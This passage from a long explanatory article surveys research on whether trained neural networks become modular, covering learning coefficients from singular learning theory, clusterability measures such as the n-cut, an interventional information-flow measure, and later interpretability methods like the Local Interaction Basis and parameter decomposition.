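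Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, deals with such cases by measuring how the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss threshold ε falls. The volume is roughly proportional to ε<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is the learning coefficient. A lower coefficient means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is broader.

A commenter on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* illustrated the difference with the loss w<sup>2k</sup>, which has a learning coefficient of 1/(2k). The Hessian at the minimum is zero for both w⁴ and w⁶, but the range of w with loss below one millionth is about 0.06 wide for w⁴ and 0.2 wide for w⁶. The broader minimum has the lower learning coefficient, 1/6 compared with 1/4.

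The theory also gives a reason to expect broad minima, but it applies to a Bayesian learner rather than to gradient descent. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it on the data. *Patterning* (2026) explains that the learner's preference between two solutions with equal loss depends on the difference in their learning coefficients multiplied by log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, a difference of ½ makes the broader solution about 100 times as probable. The commenter acknowledged that real training isn't Bayesian, but said there was mathematical and empirical evidence that these quantities still matter for it.

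### The 2024 argument from degeneracy

After joining Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Bushnaq returned to the question with Mendel and colleagues in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They call a network degenerate if its parameters can change without changing what it computes. They argue that modular networks tend to have lower learning coefficients, all else equal. The learning coefficient is half a network's effective parameter count, which is roughly the number of parameters that matter.

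Their argument depends on whether these free changes can be made together without raising the loss. If the loss is w₁², two other parameters, w₂ and w₃, can both change freely, so only one parameter matters. If the loss is w₁²w₂², either parameter can move away from zero alone, but moving both raises the loss. The zero-loss settings form a cross instead of filling a plane, and the effective parameter count is 1. The Hessian at the centre of the cross is zero, which would wrongly suggest that neither parameter matters.

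If two modules share nothing, a free change in one can't interfere with a free change in the other. The network's total freedom is then the sum of the freedom in each module, as long as the parameters that could connect them stay fixed. If the first module passes values to the second, only changes that preserve those values are certain not to interfere, so each value passed tends to reduce the total freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues require the values to be preserved on every data point. This corrects Wentworth's first argument, in which he simply weighed the number of parameters against the size of the interface.

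They also estimated how the cost depends on the strength *w* of a connection. At a loss threshold ε, the freedom lost is proportional to

$$1-2\,\frac{\log w}{\log\varepsilon}$$

for strengths between √ε and 1. Weaker connections cost nothing. If ε is 0.0001, a connection of strength 1 has the full cost, one of strength 0.1 has half of it, and one of strength 0.01 has none. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore cost as much as one of strength 1. This assumes that the connections impose independent and equally demanding conditions, which Bushnaq and colleagues thought was rarely quite true.

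Bushnaq's team acknowledged that the argument has a large gap. It leaves out the freedom a network might gain by changing the connections between its modules, so they could not conclude that more separated networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts. Real tasks might have no modular solutions with low loss, or non-modular solutions might be more common and include the one with the lowest count. The team knew of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have an advantage of their own.

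A neural network that does a calculation once and uses the result for two sub-tasks may need fewer parameters than one with a separate copy in each module. Such sharing presumably explains the non-modular 11-gate circuit. If sharing does save parameters, a preference for low effective parameter counts would work against modularity.

The 2024 paper gives a heuristic argument but does not test whether trained networks with lower learning coefficients are more modular. Its companion, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), tested a related method of rewriting a network's activations so that its parts interact less. The method worked on toy models, but in two small language models the interactions remained relatively dense and the features were no easier to interpret. Because the experiments tested the method, these results are only weak evidence against the claim about training.

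Some later work links the learning coefficient to specialisation. LOGML's *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks*, a 2025 research project outline, describes a study of a two-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The network's attention heads, which move information between words, specialised during training, and groups of heads with similar learning coefficients closely matched groups with similar roles. But the network's designers built in the heads, and a head can specialise without becoming less connected to the others. The outline proposes investigating how learning coefficients relate to emergent modularity.

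*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) gives more direct evidence about gradient descent. It compares compositional solutions, which build an answer out of simpler functions, with "fractured-entangled" ones, and finds that the compositional minima were flatter in every network architecture tested. It measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures and doesn't determine the size of a minimum. In the two-parameter example, raising the interaction from 0 to 0.8 makes the area 1.67 times larger but leaves the trace at 2.

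The same experiments measured how often training from random starting points reached a compositional solution. This was most common near one combination of network dimensions. Since the compositional minima were flatter at every combination, flatness by this measure can't be enough to make gradient descent find them.

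## The problem of measurement and the authors' later views

Both of Wentworth's arguments conclude that training favours modular networks, and nobody can test or prove that without a way to measure modularity. The reader who tried changing goals on pairs of digits had to invent a modularity score and wasn't satisfied with it. In July 2022 Bushnaq's team wrote that the existing measures were mostly ad hoc and very unlikely to lead to a theorem.

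They took this view from Wentworth, who had argued that a weak proxy for a concept is unlikely to work in all the cases people care about. A selection theorem would have to cover evolved organisms and networks of every design, so its conclusion would have to mean the same thing for all of them. For example, a measure built around the filters of an image network may make no sense for a language model.

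The team wanted a score that depends on how information flows through a network rather than on how its units are wired. They suspected that modules correspond to abstractions, which concern information, and that modular wiring only tends to accompany them, though they called this a "pretty naïve guess". The choice isn't obvious, because mutation and gradient descent both act on the wiring.

### Measures based on weights

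Researchers usually apply the Q score to a neural network by treating large weights as strong connections. The team called this "rather hacky", but hoped it would at least correlate with real modularity in many networks. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) similarly warns that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from what engineers mean by a functionally modular system.

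Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a different formula, the normalised cut or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here *W* is the total weight of the connections that leave cluster *X*<sub>i</sub>, and vol is the total connection weight of the cluster's neurons. A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated. For two triangles joined by one edge, each triangle contributes 1/7, so the n-cut is about 0.29. Moving one of the bridging nodes into the other triangle's cluster raises the n-cut to 0.7.

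Both formulas ignore biases, the constants that units add to their weighted inputs. Suppose a unit outputs zero whenever its total is negative, the sum of its weighted inputs never exceeds 50, and its bias is −100. The unit always outputs zero, but both formulas still count its connections in full. The team considered this a "pretty big red flag".

In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same, but it can change the n-cut. Filan's doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), describes this problem. When the Berkeley group added a penalty to make networks more clusterable, they had to rescale the weights after every training step, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the network more modular "in any real sense".

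### What Filan's group found

Filan and colleagues trained networks with gradient descent and also examined image classifiers that others had trained. They compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, to check whether its clusters were due only to the mix of large and small weights.

Small fully connected networks were often more clusterable than all 50 shuffled copies, especially after training with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Mid-sized image networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs mostly weren't, unless the researchers both used dropout and removed most of the connections. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

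One of their experiments resembles the digit-pair task, but its goal never changes. The network saw two images side by side and had to add their class numbers, keeping only the last digit. In the comparison task, both images belonged to the same class, so the network had less reason to process them separately. Filan and colleagues found more clustering in the networks that had to add, when measured relative to shuffled copies. But those networks' raw n-cuts were no lower, so this is only limited evidence that gradient descent produces networks that reflect the parts of a task when the goal stays fixed.

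In June 2022 Bushnaq's team reported that the same network could show statistically significant modularity on one measure and none on another. One measure used the size of the weights, and the other used derivatives, which describe how strongly one unit responds to another. The team added in a footnote that, according to Filan, the Berkeley group had repeated its experiments with a different measure and found no modularity beyond chance. The footnote did not include the measure's name or any numbers.

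The group's publications are more favourable. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) still described image classifiers as often highly clusterable, and Filan called clusterability "a common phenomenon" in 2024. The dissertation includes one null result, which comes from changing the number of clusters, not the measure. The table shows the results for ten networks trained on handwritten digits without dropout, after the group had removed most of their connections.

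| Number of clusters | Average n-cut, trained networks | Average n-cut, shuffled copies | Networks more clusterable than all 320 shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 10 of 10 |

Filan conjectured that the findings hold for any number of clusters that isn't very small or close to the number of neurons. The differences are reliable but small. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that goes to other clusters. With ten clusters, this share is about 71% in the trained networks and 74% in the shuffled ones. Training with dropout lowers it to 67%, but even then the clusters are far from being parts that interact mainly within themselves.

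Clusters would still be useful if each did a distinct job. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by switching off one cluster at a time and comparing the damage with the effect of switching off random neurons in the same layer. They grouped neurons into clusters by their weights or by correlations in their activity. Unusually many clusters were important, but the typical cluster often wasn't. In one ImageNet network, VGG-16, the average cluster mattered more than a random group of neurons, while in another, ResNet-18, it mattered slightly less.

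Hod and colleagues also looked for images that strongly excited a whole cluster at once. They could usually excite real clusters more strongly than random groups, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related features. But the clusters did not specialise in particular classes, and by one measure they were less specialised than random groups. Bushnaq's team thought using correlations was a step in the right direction, since correlations reflect what neurons do. But two neurons can be correlated without communicating, a problem the team's own proposal was meant to address.

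### The July 2022 proposal

The natural way to measure shared information is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another. The team illustrated this measure's weakness with a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture, using a completely separate part for each. If ducks cast many of the shadows in the training pictures, the two counts will rise and fall together, so the parts will have high mutual information even though neither sends the other any information.

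Subtracting whatever both parts could have learned from the input would remove all the information, including any that one part sent to the other, because everything inside the network is a fixed function of the input. The team compared this to someone receiving the prime factors of a large number. The recipient could in principle have worked them out, but still learns something by receiving them.

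Their solution was to intervene. They would run the network normally and record how often part B takes each value. Then they would run it again with B set to values drawn from the same distribution but unrelated to the current input, and see how part C responds. The proposed measure was

$$I(B\!:\!C)=\sum_{b,c}P_B(b)\,P_C(c\mid do(B=b))\,\log_2\frac{P_C(c\mid do(B=b))}{P_C(c)}$$

where *do*(B = b) means that the experimenter has forced B to take the value *b*. The team had no proof that this was the right formula. It seemed to work in a simple thought experiment with coin tosses, but they had not tried it on anything more complicated.

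Coin tosses are also enough to expose a problem. In each row below, the input A is a fair coin and B copies it.

| What C does | Ordinary mutual information of B and C | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Copies B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Copies A | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Outputs 1 if A and B differ, otherwise 0 | 0 bits | Infinite |

The measure gives the right answer in the first two rows. In the last row, C is always 0 in normal operation because A and B never differ. Forcing B makes them differ half the time, so C takes a value whose normal probability is zero, and the formula divides by that probability. Using C's probabilities from the second run in the denominator would avoid this, but the result would then be 0 bits even though C changes every time B does. A working version would probably have to account for C's other inputs.

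The team suggested scoring a whole network by splitting its neurons into two groups in every possible way and measuring how much information each pair of groups exchanges. The split with the least exchange would define the modules, and the score would be the average exchange across all splits divided by this minimum. A score of 10 would mean the modules exchange a tenth as much information as the average pair of groups. Very small groups naturally exchange little, so the formula would also need a correction for size, which the team left open.

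Even 20 neurons can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, so the team proposed estimating the average from a sample of splits and searching for the minimum with a genetic algorithm, perhaps guided by a measure that is faster to compute, such as the old one based on weights. They also didn't know how to handle groups that span several layers and send information in both directions.

A commenter asked how to estimate the probabilities when a group contains many neurons. The team planned to sort each neuron's activity into about ten ranges and count how often it fell in each range across the training data. That works for a single neuron, but 20 neurons with ten ranges each have 10<sup>20</sup> possible joint states. With tens of thousands of training images, most of the states that occur might occur only once, so the counts would be of little use for estimating the probabilities.

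At the end of the post, the team doubted whether modules should consist of neurons at all. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a network's real working parts may be combinations of neurons rather than individual ones. In that case, even a perfect measure of information flow would give misleading answers when applied to groups of single neurons. The team began to consider defining modules as sets of directions in the space of a layer's activations, but said this idea was in its infancy.

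### Bushnaq's search for better units

Bushnaq took up this doubt in later research, leading the theory for *The Local Interaction Basis*. The paper's method replaces the neurons in each layer with combinations of neurons that should interact less. It then graphs how these combinations influence one another and searches the graph for modules.

Ideally, the researchers would have looked for modules they could disconnect by removing only a few nodes. Finding these took too much computation, so they used a version of the Q score, which Bushnaq's team had called hacky two years earlier. The edges now represented how strongly one combination influences another, which answers some of the old objections. The paper presented the analysis as a first proof of concept.

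In one test, *The Local Interaction Basis* used five small transformers that add two numbers and wrap around at 113, as a clock does at 12. Such networks usually solve the task with waves of several frequencies, so the researchers looked for one module per frequency. The modules mostly matched the frequencies in one network, but the researchers had picked it as the simplest and adjusted a setting for it. The modules were less clear in the other four. Since there was good reason to expect separate parts in these networks, the unclear results may be a failure of the method more than evidence against modules.

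The method did better at finding sparse interactions in small networks trained on CIFAR-10, where 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The networks distinguished animals from vehicles mainly along a single direction in each layer. However, they classified fewer than half of the photographs correctly, so they may have relied on simple cues such as colour.

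In GPT2-small, an early language model with about 85 million parameters, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions while raising the loss by less than 0.1, which they considered a relatively large increase. They found no evidence of modularity in the interaction graphs of either language model they tested. They suspected they were wrong to assume that a layer represents no more features than it has dimensions. If a model packs in more features by letting them overlap, their method can't separate them and would miss any modules made of them.

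By January 2025 Bushnaq had co-written a post titled *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. That month, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's parameters instead of its activations. Co-author Lee Sharkey told Filan in a 2025 podcast interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, that they did this because parameters are closer to the computations themselves, while activations are the results.

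The method treats all the network's parameters as one long list of numbers and looks for several lists, called components, that add up to it. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. The algorithm estimates how much each component contributed to an output, runs the network again with only the few that contributed most, and adjusts them so that the new output matches the original.

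None of these requirements is that components interact weakly. A successful decomposition would therefore show that the network does not need most of its components on any given input, but the components it does use could still be densely connected. They would be separable, but not necessarily modules in Wentworth's sense.

Sharkey was also undecided about whether a network has one true set of components or whether researchers should prefer the shortest description that works. A selection theorem has to be about the network itself, so if several equally good descriptions divide the network differently, the theorem would need to specify which division it is about.

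### Revisions and changes of topic

The clearest change of mind in this later work is about the units of analysis. Bushnaq moved from neurons to directions in activation space, and then to components of the parameters, after explaining why the earlier choices seemed inadequate. The 2024 degeneracy paper still argued that training might favour modules, so the change of units was not a rejection of that idea.

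Judging by their titles, four of Bushnaq's posts up to February 2025 are about the modularity project, all from April to July 2022, and one from that August is about broad minima. None of the later titles indicates a final report or a retraction. McDougall moved to a different topic and built a tool for displaying the features that researchers find in language models. *The Local Interaction Basis* adapted this tool for its figures. McDougall doesn't seem to have published a verdict on the earlier work.

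Wentworth doesn't appear to have withdrawn the prediction that trained networks have modules, or to have proved the theorem. A reader who reviewed the original proposal for selection theorems a couple of years later still thought it was valuable. The reader hadn't seen much research on it since, though, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that point.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

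Recent reviews give different impressions of how modular ordinary networks are, partly because they define a part differently. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) concludes that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, attention heads or layers. Like a neuron, an attention head may have more than one function, even though designers built it in as a unit. This conclusion does not rule out modules that follow other boundaries. Bushnaq is one of the review's 29 authors, though it includes a warning that it may not reflect each author's views.

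In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) argues that modularity is a basic principle of both brains and AI. The review counts stacked layers and separate expert sub-networks as modular, but designers choose these structures, so they can't show that training produces modules.

Two earlier studies that Salatiello cites are more relevant. In them, training on several tasks promoted modularity in image networks and in recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. Salatiello suggests that Kashtan and Alon's results may explain this. If so, several tasks with shared parts might be enough to produce modularity, even without a goal that changes over time. The comparison is loose, because Kashtan and Alon's networks evolved under one goal at a time, and learning several tasks together doesn't favor quick adaptation after a switch as strongly.
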